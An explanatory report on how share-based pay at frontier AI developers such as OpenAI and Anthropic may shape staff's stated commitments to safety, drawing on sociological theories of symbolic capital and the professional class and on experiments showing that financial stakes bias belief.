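# Stated safety values and material incentives among AI developers' staff

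## What AI developers' staff own and what they say about safety

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, pay their staff partly in shares. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known. Many of their staff also say that AI could do enormous harm, and some say they are building it to protect the public. Shareholders usually gain when a company trains stronger models sooner and sells more of them. Caution can mean delaying a model, turning away customers or, in the extreme case, stopping development. Staff, employers and critics disagree about how owning shares affects people's judgement under these conditions, and about how an outsider could tell.

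In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving from a grant-making organisation with a long interest in AI risk to a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's future. He thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He still took the job, which came with the prospect of Anthropic shares. When a reader asked how he could be comfortable with that, Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that people who choose safety over sales lose money by it, and would lose a lot if the company dropped out of the race. He said he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

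### How staff equity works

Equity means shares, options or profit units in the employer, given as part of pay. An option is a right to buy a share later at a set price. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of an option to buy a share for $10 when it is now worth $50, which leaves the employee $40 ahead before tax. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions.

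Granted equity usually becomes the employee's own over time, on a schedule called vesting. A cliff is the minimum stay before any of it vests. Many technology companies vest equity over four years with a one-year cliff. Someone with a grant of 20,000 shares would then own none after eleven months, 5,000 after twelve months, 10,000 after two years, and all of them after four. A researcher in her eleventh month would therefore miss 5,000 shares due to vest within weeks if she resigned over a safety decision or was dismissed for objecting to it. OpenAI told staff in late 2025 that it would drop its six-month cliff, which eases the pressure on the newest employees but doesn't change the later years of vesting.

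Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because no public market exists for them, so companies may arrange tender offers, in which staff can sell some shares for cash. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists three at OpenAI: $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the summer of 2026. More than 600 current and former employees sold shares in the October 2025 round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, together accounting for about a third of the money. Staff sold only about two thirds of the $10.3 billion that OpenAI had authorised, which Mediafax's *OpenAI vinde acțiuni de 6,6 miliarde de dolari pentru a-și motiva angajații* attributes to confidence in the company. Staff who had not reached the limit could have sold more shares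 to reduce their stake in OpenAI's success, but chose to keep them.

After a company lists on the stock market, staff usually cannot sell their shares until a lock-up period ends. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that this stops insiders from selling heavily straight after the listing. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, lifts its restrictions in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's annual results. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that, beyond that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. The plans are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also prevent an employee who learns of a serious problem with a model from selling shares before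 speaking about it. If the news lowers the share price, that employee's remaining shares lose value too.

### How much is at stake

OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people. That was about 34 times the inflation-adjusted average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that appeared in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Stock-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, compared with about $6 billion for all of 2025 (the average multiplied by the number of employees).

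The best figures for Anthropic cover the equity staff hold rather than their annual pay. At the end of September 2026, options on 1.77 billion shares and another 1.03 billion restricted stock units were outstanding. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* valued these at $232.5 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, or nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. This average is a poor guide to what any one employee has, because it ignores tax and the cost of exercising the options (about $5 billion in total), it includes awards that have not vested, and holdings are very uneven. Options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, so early hires hold far more than late ones.

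Anthropic has not disclosed individual holdings, so nobody outside the company knows how uneven they are. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives two estimates. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, put about 600 employees above $100 million and 96% of staff above $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, counted roughly 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. The estimates differ partly because Sacra counted only vested equity and used a somewhat lower company valuation. By either estimate, the wealth reaches well beyond researchers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a 2024 advertisement for an administrative post that involved managing executives' calendars. The advertisement offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

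Google and Meta staff hold shares in large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Once the shares vest, they can sell them more easily than staff at private companies can, and a setback in AI development would hurt only part of the business behind those shares. They face the same conflict between safety and financial interest. It is probably weaker per dollar held, though large awards can make up the difference.

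A worked example gives a sense of scale. Suppose an employee held Anthropic shares worth $1 million in March 2025, when a funding round valued the company at $61.5 billion, the price that Anthropic also used for a staff buyback described in The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The listing price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. If the employee's slice of the company had stayed the same, the holding would have become

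$1 million × (1,500 ÷ 61.5) ≈ $24.4 million.

The true figure is lower, because Anthropic has since issued new shares, which diluted the old ones. If dilution had cut the holding's share of the company by a fifth, it would be worth $19.5 million before tax. Share prices avoid this problem, but the published ones don't go back as far. Anthropic staff could sell at $25.91 a share in an April 2026 tender offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Those who waited for the listing seven months later had a little over three times as much.

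On the undiluted figure, a 10% fall in the share price costs this employee about $2.4 million. That equals six or seven years of salary for a staff software engineer at Anthropic, which was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for the role in August 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). A 10% fall is modest for this share, since Anthropic's market value closed its first day of trading at about $1.76 trillion and had slipped closer to $1 trillion nine days later (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

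Not every employee has $2.4 million at stake in each safety decision. A junior researcher who argues for delaying a model will rarely move the share price, and probably knows it, but she can lose her job and the unvested part of her grant. An executive who can order the delay is directly exposed to its effect on the share price, and usually holds far more shares. Carlsmith makes the same point about leaders, who have the most equity and influence.

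### What the companies profess, and who works there

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its mission is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, and its business also became a public benefit corporation in a 2025 restructuring. Google DeepMind says it aims to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Meta has put more weight on giving people access to powerful AI than on preventing catastrophe, so its staff have less of a stated safety mission to live up to.

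Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that money could interfere with safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained a delay to the company's stock market listing by saying that he wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". Nairametrics' *OpenAI seeks $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) connects this remark with new safety requirements. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's interviewers have asked job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Mills also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

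Company statements are a bad guide to what individual staff believe. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the gravest risks. But the company grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five arrived during those 21 months. Some came for the safety work, while others wanted interesting engineering or good pay and never claimed anything else. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that when an interviewer asked whether they would be happy with a stock price of zero, they said no, and the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. That answer is not hypocritical, because people can only be hypocrites about values they have claimed to hold.

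### Three explanations

If an employee who holds a few million dollars in shares says that safety comes first, there are three broad ways to explain the statement.

An employee's statement about safety may express a sincere commitment, meaning that the stated value guides her conduct even when following it is against her interests. An employee with such a commitment will sometimes do things that a purely self-interested colleague would not, such as pressing for a delay that lowers the value of her own shares.

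A staff member's statement about safety may express a motivated belief, held in good faith but biased towards what benefits the believer. The bias is more likely to affect the argument that, since someone will build the technology, careful people should build it first, and that this company's people are the careful ones. It is less likely to affect the belief that AI is dangerous, which on its face is inconvenient for an AI shareholder. The argument turns that danger from a reason to stop into a reason to continue, and it is very hard to check.

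What staff say about safety may also be strategic framing, in which people state a value they don't hold, or don't act on, because doing so can help with recruitment, sales and regulators. In *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, Fore (2026) reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so. A chief executive might make this request sincerely, to push the whole industry towards safety, or cynically, to win the contest for talent, so we can't infer the motive from the request alone.

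The explanations predict different things, at least in principle. Strategic framing implies that people say different things in public than among friends. Motivated belief implies no such gap, but opinions should drift as the stake grows. Only sincere commitment predicts that people will regularly make substantial sacrifices. An interview question about a hypothetical crash is a poor test of these predictions, because candidates give up nothing by answering and some spend thousands of dollars on coaching.

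In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who held equity wrote that its value had almost no effect on his or her decisions and did not come to mind when arguing internally for commercially costly steps. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence of its absence. The employee conceded that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim but still believed it. The employee's own account can't settle the question, because someone unaware of a bias would report the same experience as someone without one.

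More than one explanation can be true of the same person. Carlsmith said openly that he gave weight to the donations his shares might fund, and also to his own security, his freedom to choose later work, and his family. He worried about the effect on his judgement. Someone might sincerely fear AI, persuade herself too easily that her employer is the safest place to work on it, and then give a recruit a more flattering account of her reasons. It is more useful to ask which of these best explains a particular act than which one describes who she "really" is.

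A value can be both sincere and profitable. A vegetarian who opens a vegetarian restaurant doesn't stop caring about animals because the restaurant succeeds. But profit removes evidence of sincerity, since conviction and self-interest then lead to the same conduct. Mills gives the example of Anthropic, which refused to give the US military unfettered use of its models and lost government contracts. Its Claude app then went to the top of the US app store charts. She concludes that it is unclear whether the refusal reduced the company's revenue overall.

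It is debatable whether warning about AI goes against a shareholder's financial interest. One commenter on Carlsmith's post suggested that a shareholder's warning should be more credible because it does. But the commenter doubted that this would persuade the public, because many people already think companies talk about extinction to make their product sound powerful. The same warning might be more convincing inside the company, where everyone knows how a delay would affect the shares.

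### Interests other than money

An employee who sold every share would still have personal interests at stake. The Anthropic employee who dismissed the influence of equity listed other pressures: a stable, high-status job, a social circle at work, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. These may well matter more from day to day, since employees see their colleagues more often than they check their investments.

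Access to computing power is another incentive. Frontier experiments need thousands of specialised chips, which few universities can afford, and Lazzaro describes access to them as a way to attract recruits, alongside pay. A researcher who resigns on principle may lose the ability to do this research, including work on safety. Career prospects have mixed effects. A few years at a leading developer help staff get jobs elsewhere, and a reputation for making trouble may rule out some of those jobs, but Lazzaro also suggests that engineers might avoid companies they see as reckless for fear of sharing the blame later.

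Altman is the clearest example of why counting shares is not enough to identify a conflict of interest. As of February 2026 he held no equity in OpenAI and drew a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune (2026). Judged by stock alone, he would have less of a conflict than a junior engineer who held OpenAI shares, even though he ran the company and investors valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

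## What theories of symbolic capital and professional class predict

Altman may have held no shares in OpenAI, but its success still brought him fame, authority and the attention of governments. Sociologists have argued for decades that people compete for such things much as they compete for money, and that a reputation for not caring about money can help them win. Their theories can be used to predict how AI developers' staff will talk about safety, but the theorists wrote about artists, social workers, professors and activists. They did not make these predictions and might have rejected them.

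### Bourdieu on the interest in disinterestedness

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used "symbolic capital" to mean recognised honour, prestige or moral standing that brings power or money. In *Practical Reason* (1998), he asked whether anyone can act without self-interest.

Bourdieu observes that business, science, art and public administration, which he calls fields, each have their own rules and prizes. People inside a field take its prizes seriously, while outsiders may not see the point. His example is a sculpture in the cathedral at Auch, in France, of two monks fighting over a prior's staff, a prize worth fighting for only to a monk.

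In some fields, people succeed by showing that they don't care about money. Painters in nineteenth-century France earned other painters' respect by refusing to paint for the market, and civil servants have to show that they serve the public rather than themselves. Anyone who wants to succeed in such a field has what Bourdieu calls an "interest in disinterestedness". The admiration they earn from others in the field is symbolic capital. It depends on an audience that shares the field's standard, so a mathematician who turns down a cash prize will mainly impress other mathematicians.

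This standing can then lead to jobs and money. Bourdieu's essay *The Forms of Capital* (1986) describes how people convert one kind of capital into another, which usually takes time and effort. A researcher who becomes known for putting safety before profit might later lead a safety team, advise a government or raise money for her own company.

Bourdieu put a lot of effort into denying that this is an accusation of hypocrisy. He thinks people who grow up in a field get a feel for what it rewards and do it without calculating, much as a good tennis player runs to where the ball is going to be without working out its path. He retells a story from the sociologist Norbert Elias about a duke who gave his son a purse of money. When the son boasted six months later that he hadn't spent any of it, the duke threw the purse out of the window. A boy raised like that becomes generous because that is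 how noblemen behave, not in order to earn the honour his generosity brings him. In a reply to the philosopher Jon Elster, Bourdieu (1988) called this "an intentionality without intention".

An AI researcher who trained among people who admire caution may sincerely value it too, without having talked herself into it. But Bourdieu thought that such dispositions last where the surrounding field keeps rewarding them. Most of Anthropic's staff joined recently. If they care less about AI risk than the early employees did, acts of caution that require sacrifice now bring less admiration than they used to, and we should expect fewer of them.

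Money can weaken a code of honour. Bourdieu thinks La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century writer who saw calculation behind every noble gesture, was wrong about aristocrats whose code of honour was intact but right about those whose code was breaking down. In Algeria, Bourdieu had studied communities where honour weakened as money spread and people began to put a price on work. A listed share price lets AI staff estimate how much money acting on a principle would cost them. If Bourdieu is right, caution will be less automatic for them after a stock market listing than before it.

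Among the Algerian families Bourdieu studied, the official rule was that a man should marry his cousin on his father's side, but only about 3% of marriages followed it. A man who married such a cousin because he could find nobody else could still say he had done it out of respect for the rule, and people gave him credit. Bourdieu thinks rewards like this, including the ones hypocrites collect, are among the main reasons virtue makes any progress in history. An AI developer whose staff gain standing by being careful should get more careful work from them, whatever their motives.

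### Professionals who offer to protect the public

It is hard to predict from Bourdieu's theory which causes AI staff will take up. A history of American professionals is more helpful. In *The professional-managerial class*, Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich (1977) argued that salaried, educated workers who neither own the firm nor do manual work form a class with interests of its own. This class includes engineers, scientists, managers, teachers and social workers. The Ehrenreichs, writing for the American left, thought its main function was to keep capitalist society running, and estimated that it made up 20 to 25% of the US population.

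The professional class grew quickly between 1890 and 1920, when workers and owners were often in violent conflict. Its members offered to settle the conflict with expertise, and their reforms created jobs for people like themselves. Laws on child labour and school attendance required inspectors and truant officers, and city reform required planners, engineers and statisticians. In 1907 Edward Ross, a professor and reformer, wrote that unless the public became much shrewder about fraud, it would have to "turn over the defense of society to professionals".

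According to Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich, professions typically claim specialised knowledge, ethical standards that include service to the public, and freedom from outside control. They see the ethical claim as a way to reassure everyone else that what is good for the profession is good for society. This implies that AI developers' staff will favour remedies that need AI experts, such as model evaluations, audits and research into how models work, and will seldom propose a blunt rule that an ordinary official could enforce, such as a ban on new frontier models.

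This prediction is a weak test of self-interest, because experts also recommend expert work when it is needed. Factory inspection gave inspectors salaried jobs, but it also served the workers. The Ehrenreichs themselves describe many of these reforms as progressive. Recommending expert work would count against AI staff only if they passed over a simpler remedy that they had good reason to think would work better.

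The definition of the professional-managerial class also only partly fits AI researchers. They are clearly salaried mental workers, as the definition requires, but members of the class don't own the means of production, and Anthropic's staff held awards equal to roughly 15% of the company's value when it listed. The Ehrenreichs put people who own a large part of a corporation's stock and personally control the corporation in the ruling class. An engineer with $20 million in shares and no say over what the company releases fits neither description. She also differs from the indebted, underemployed graduates with whom the Ehrenreichs' later *Death of a Yuppie Dream* begins its account of the class's decline.

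Much of the Ehrenreichs' history of the professional class is about professionals fighting their employers. Professors fought trustees over academic freedom, and engineers complained that businessmen blocked sensible reforms. But shares give professionals a reason to side with the owners. If the theory is right, AI staff with large shareholdings should be less willing to fight management over safety than academics or civil servants who do similar work for a salary.

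The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner attributed a larger ambition to educated workers in *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979). His "new class" consists of intellectuals and technical experts. Its members live off what he calls cultural capital, meaning training and credentials that entitle them to an income much as a factory entitles its owner to one. *Bureaucracies of virtue and power* (Sandall, 1983) attacks the book but quotes it at length, including a passage in which Gouldner writes that members of the new class think the most competent people should govern the world, and that they themselves are the most competent. He calls the dream of the philosopher king the new class's deepest fantasy.

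Gouldner thought the new class wanted a larger share of national income, and that this shaped its idea of equality. According to a 1980 review in Partisan Review, its members can be egalitarian about rents, stocks and profits without losing anything themselves, because these belong to the old rich, while they defend the privileges that come with their own expertise. AI staff are again hard to fit into the theory, because they have both the expertise and the stocks.

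Gouldner also expected the new class to pursue its interests with as little effort as possible, and to try negotiation and threats before open conflict. AI staff who followed this pattern would write internal memos and threaten to resign much more often than they resigned. But sincere employees might do the same, since they have no need to resign if a letter gets a dangerous release delayed.

Gouldner's most useful prediction is about who experts think should decide. Vassar College's *February 20, 1978* (1978) records a lecture in which he described the battle over nuclear energy as one between experts on the left and experts on the right, with everyone else usually powerless. Disputes over AI could follow the same pattern. A researcher who wants to slow development and one who wants to speed it up may disagree about almost everything, yet both assume that people like them should decide.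 If so, we should rarely see either propose a veto for people without technical training.

Gouldner thought the new class was partly selfish but also benefited everyone by opposing censorship and expecting authorities to give reasons. He called it a flawed universal class, and Szelenyi (1982) used the phrase in the title *Gouldner's theory of intellectuals as a flawed universal class*.

### al-Gharbi on altruism and competition for status

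Musa al-Gharbi, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, updated these ideas in *We Have Never Been Woke* (2024), which is about talk of social justice among people he calls symbolic capitalists. In an interview, *Symbolic capitalists and "awokenings", with Musa al-Gharbi* (Lindsey and al-Gharbi, 2025), he says that they make a living from "what we know, who we know, and how we're known". He avoids the word "class" because tenured professors, for example, have far more pay and security than adjuncts. He lists technology among the symbolic professions, so he would presumably count AI researchers. Applying his argument to AI safety, however, is this report's extension of it.

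He argues that these professions asked for high pay, prestige and autonomy on the grounds that everyone would benefit, especially the worst off. Their members could then rise by appearing committed to the disadvantaged, and could lose their jobs if rivals convinced others that they had bad values. A moral accusation is therefore useful in competing for a job, even when the accuser sincerely believes it. By the same logic, we should expect AI staff to use safety arguments against rivals for jobs and research budgets, and to accuse competing companies of recklessness.

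The theory also predicts when people will speak. Al-Gharbi identifies four waves of social-justice activism in the United States, beginning in the 1920s, the mid-1960s, the late 1980s and after 2010. He finds that these waves tend to come when elites, or people who expected to become elites, are in trouble. In the first two, their troubles included the risk of being sent to war. Opposition to war was an important cause for activists in both, and in his account these elites mostly lost interest in it once the draft ended. Gouldner had already identified blocked careers as a source of radicalism, citing a forecast that 580,000 people with doctorates would compete for 187,000 suitable openings in the United States between 1972 and 1985.

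AI researchers have been in the opposite position, with employers competing for them. If career trouble drives moral protest, they should have protested fairly little while their skills were scarce, and should protest more if AI starts to replace them. If they mainly respond to danger, their protests should increase as models become more capable. The two explanations will become hard to tell apart if the models that can do AI research are also the dangerous ones, because they would threaten researchers' careers and the public at the same time.

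al-Gharbi applies the theory to opponents of "wokeness" too, and the same should go for AI. An investor who calls safety researchers self-serving has a reputation and a portfolio of his own.

### Policies on paper and good deeds in public

A company with sincere staff can still fail to do what it promises. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect them to, and that such policies often get in the way of the work. Organisations cope by decoupling, or keeping their declared policies separate from their daily practice. They avoid close inspection and measure activity instead of results. For example, a hospital can count the patients it treats rather than those it cures.

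An AI developer that decoupled its safety policy from its work would publish long safety frameworks and count the tests it had run, but not track how often a test had stopped a release. This can happen without anyone being cynical, because a safety team can do honest work for years while the people who set the release date ignore it. Meyer and Rowan's theory is therefore more about what companies do than about what their staff believe, though it does predict that staff will face pressure not to look too closely at the gap between policy and work.

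The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole dealt with individuals in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In their model, people do good deeds because they care about the cause, because they want a reward, and because they want to look good. Observers see the deed and have to guess at the reasons. Suppose that altruism and greed vary independently between people, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_y, and that the deed pays at a rate y. In the simplest version of the model, when someone does more good than expected, the weight that observers should give to altruism as the explanation is

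σ_a² ÷ (σ_a² + y²σ_y²).

If people vary as much in greed as in altruism, the weight is 1 when the deed is unpaid, one half when y is 1, and one tenth when y is 3. Publicity has a similar effect if some people care about their image more than others do, because a larger audience gives vain people more reason to act. Paying for good deeds can even reduce their number, because people who act lose some of the reputation they would have earned by acting unpaid.

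At a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals, a public warning about AI may help the employee's career and the company's brand. Meta has put less weight on catastrophic risk, so a Meta researcher who gave the same warning could expect less reward for it, and the warning would be better evidence that she meant it. A private objection made for no reward would be better evidence still, but outsiders seldom hear about such objections.

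### The predictions side by side

The table sets one prediction from each theory beside what we should see if staff are sincerely committed.

| Theory | What AI staff will do if the theory is right | What sincerely committed staff will do |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic capital | Make sacrifices that their colleagues can see and admire | Also make sacrifices that nobody sees or that colleagues dislike |
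| Professional-managerial class | Favour remedies that create work for AI experts | Favour whatever is most likely to work, even if it abolishes their own jobs |
| New class | Seek authority for technical staff and never propose a veto for outsiders | Accept an outside veto if it would make AI safer |
| Symbolic capitalists | Speak out most when their own careers are in trouble | Speak out when the danger grows, even if their careers are going well |
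| Decoupling | Write safety policies but never propose checking whether they change releases | Press for checks that could delay a release |
| Signalling | Do more for safety when it is public or well rewarded | Do much the same in private and for no reward |

The predictions about what staff will "never" propose are the easiest to test, because a few serious counterexamples would refute them. The other predictions are about tendencies. Some staff will behave as each theory predicts and others won't, so a single case can't confirm or refute them.

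### What a single statement costs a shareholder

None of the predictions in the table depends on the share price. Although AI staff have a lot invested in it, shares give an individual employee little reason to keep quiet.

Take the Anthropic employee from the earlier example, who would lose about $2.4 million if the share price fell by 10%. Suppose that she is thinking of warning the public about a model, and that her warning would raise the chance of such a fall by one in ten thousand. The expected cost to her is

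$2.4 million × 1/10,000 = $240.

That is less than two hours' base salary for a staff engineer. A 10% fall would cost shareholders $150 billion in total, so their combined expected loss is about $15 million, almost all of it borne by people other than her. Economists call this a free-rider problem. The company gives her shares so that she will protect its value, but she can leave that to others and still benefit from her small stake.

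The one-in-ten-thousand figure is only an illustration. If she had proof of a serious cover-up, the chance of a 10% fall might be one in ten, and the expected cost would be $240,000. The cost is also high for an executive who can personally delay a major release. For most staff and most statements, however, if equity influences what people say, it must do so in some other way.

The financial incentive to stay silent could work through forfeiture. If an employee has $1 million in unvested shares and a 1% chance of losing them for speaking, her expected cost is $10,000, more than 40 times her expected loss through the share price. Damage to her career could cost her even more. Her colleagues also have a reason to discourage her, because on the same assumptions about the share price, their combined expected loss is about $2.3 million. That averages only a few hundred dollars each, but it could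 be enough to make them stop inviting her to lunch, which takes almost no effort.

Owning shares in the company might also change what an employee believes, in which case nobody would need to threaten her. Experimenters have tested whether money affects belief by giving people a financial stake in a conclusion.

The small cost also limits the credit that staff can claim. An employee who accepts an expected loss of $240 on her shares to warn the public may well be sincere, but that loss doesn't prove it. Risking unvested pay, future work or friendships would be stronger evidence.

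### Can evidence count against these theories?

The theory of symbolic capital doesn't predict whether a researcher will keep her shares or give them away, because it explains both equally well. A critic can say that she wants the money if she keeps them and the honour if she gives them away. Bourdieu admits that even the most devoted people can be suspected of seeking the rewards of saintliness.

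I think this objection succeeds against the way people often use the theories, but not against the theories themselves. A critic can say in advance whose admiration the researcher wants and what it is likely to bring her. If he names her colleagues, and she then gives up her shares, loses their respect and gets no better job, he was wrong about her. If he replies that she must have been trying to impress some other audience, or her own conscience, his theory no longer rules anything out.

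Another objection is that class explains very little about individuals. The Ehrenreichs accept this, and warn that the idea stops being useful when people expect it to predict everyone's actions. *The New Class*, a sceptical essay in Dissent magazine, goes further, arguing that the "new class" may be both new and a class and still explain little about political and cultural change. If the same is true in AI, researchers might share a background, an income and a way of talking, but their views on safety would depend mostly on the evidence they have seen.

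The theories can also lead people to commit the genetic fallacy, which is to reject a claim because of where it came from. Even if safety researchers owe their salaries to the belief that AI is dangerous, AI could still be dangerous, just as tooth decay is real even though dentists make money from it. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, we should test the model rather than study the tester's career.

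Nobody can check today whether the world is safer because a particular company stayed in the race, so outsiders have to rely partly on the judgement of people who work there. It is reasonable to ask what those people gain from that judgement. Their interest is a reason to trust them less, but not to believe the opposite of what they say.

al-Gharbi would say that much of this argument about sincerity is beside the point. In a set of replies to readers, al-Gharbi, in *You Ask, I Answer*, writes that he takes sincerity for granted. He thinks that most people mean what they say about social justice, and that they can benefit from the problems they condemn while still seeing themselves as the good guys. He is more interested in what people do and who ends up with the money and the jobs.

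This is a useful correction to critics who treat evidence of an interest as proof of a lie. But by "sincere", al-Gharbi means only that people believe what they say. Someone whose honest beliefs always suited her interests would be sincere in this sense and still fail every test in the right-hand column of the table. The difference matters when deciding how far to trust an AI developer's staff, because people with such beliefs will let the public down when safety becomes expensive.

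### What rich technologists say they believe

Two studies cover the views of technology founders and billionaires, but neither covers employees or AI safety. Founders have even more money at stake than staff, though, so a crude theory of self-interest ought to predict their views well.

Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself*, compared 49,790 tweets by some of the richest people in technology with the same number from a random sample of American users. The rich group was the 30 people on the Forbes list of the 100 richest in technology who had verified English-language Twitter accounts. Words related to merit appeared in 4,633 of the rich group's tweets and 2,267 of the others, about 9% against 5%. They also studied letters from 17 tech billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth. Tech billionaires often promised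 to make the world a better place, but no more so than other very rich people.

Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the tech elite are not hypocrites. In their view, the elite are sincerely devoted to good causes, often with missionary zeal, but fail to understand how great wealth undermines democratic equality. This may be true, but it is hard to see how counting words could show it, since an insincere billionaire with a good publicist would use the same words as a sincere one. The list of merit words also includes "great", "value" and "important", so an enthusiastic product announcement could count as evidence of a belief in meritocracy.

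The other study's findings are harder to explain by self-interest. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, argued that the elites of one industry can share distinctive values as well as interests. They drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and ran the survey in February 2017, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*. More than 600 founders replied, Ferenstein reports in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*. The median respondent was a millionaire running a company with 100 employees, and the respondents' companies had raised a total of $19.6 billion. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed political donors and the general public, as they explain in Good Authority.

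The founders mostly voted for Democrats and strongly supported redistribution through higher taxes, which people like them would have to pay. But they were as conservative as Republicans on regulation. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Broockman accepted that self-interest explained some of this, but said that the founders' values mattered as well. Some of the evidence came from questions such as whether Uber should charge more when demand is high. Most founders have no financial stake in Uber's prices, so their answers are evidence of how they feel about markets in general.

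Founders' support for higher taxes would be hard to explain if they cared only about money. Gouldner's theory explains their views slightly better, because he expected educated experts to guard their autonomy, and regulation threatens a founder's autonomy in a way that taxes do not. But he expected them to be egalitarian about other people's capital, and these founders were willing to have their own taxed. They may also simply believe that markets work well and that the poor need help, which is an ordinary combination of views.

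The founders gave up nothing by answering a survey, so these results don't show what they would give up in practice. They suggest that we should ask AI staff about control as well as money. A researcher may be willing to pay more tax on her shares and still object to a regulator who could stop her project.

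## Experiments on whether a financial stake changes belief

A survey can't show whether founders' money shaped their views on regulation or whether people with those views tend to become founders. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning financial stakes at random. If people with a stake then reach different conclusions from people without one, the stake is probably the reason. The participants so far have been students, auditors, debaters and ordinary voters rather than AI researchers, and most had only a few dollars to gain.

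### Taking sides

In the best-known experiment, from *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), two people took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, with the plaintiff claiming $100,000. Both sides read the same file and predicted what a judge had awarded after reading it. Accurate predictions earned a reward, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across this series of experiments, plaintiffs still predicted almost twice as much as defendants on average.

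The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took. In the 1995 experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle if they learned which side they were on before reading the file, compared with 6% if they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same money at stake by the time they negotiated, so the difference must have come from how they read the file.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful. That is generous, because their own Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. The effect may well be real, but the original estimate of its size is unreliable.

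Professionals also favor the side they work for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five problems to which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had good reason to guard against bias, because their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

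In a second experiment, with 112 members of the public, Moore and his co-authors tested whether money mattered. Half of the participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and they earned a $3 bonus if it was close to a figure from accounting and finance professors. The professors' figure was $14 million, while sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Since the valuations were private and the bonus rewarded accuracy, most agents presumably believed what they wrote.

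How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these valuations. Some received a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped that their client would reward them with more work. Moore and colleagues conclude that loyalty to a client influenced private beliefs more than money did. But the experiment had only 56 agents in six groups, about nine in each, and they were playing for a few dollars, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

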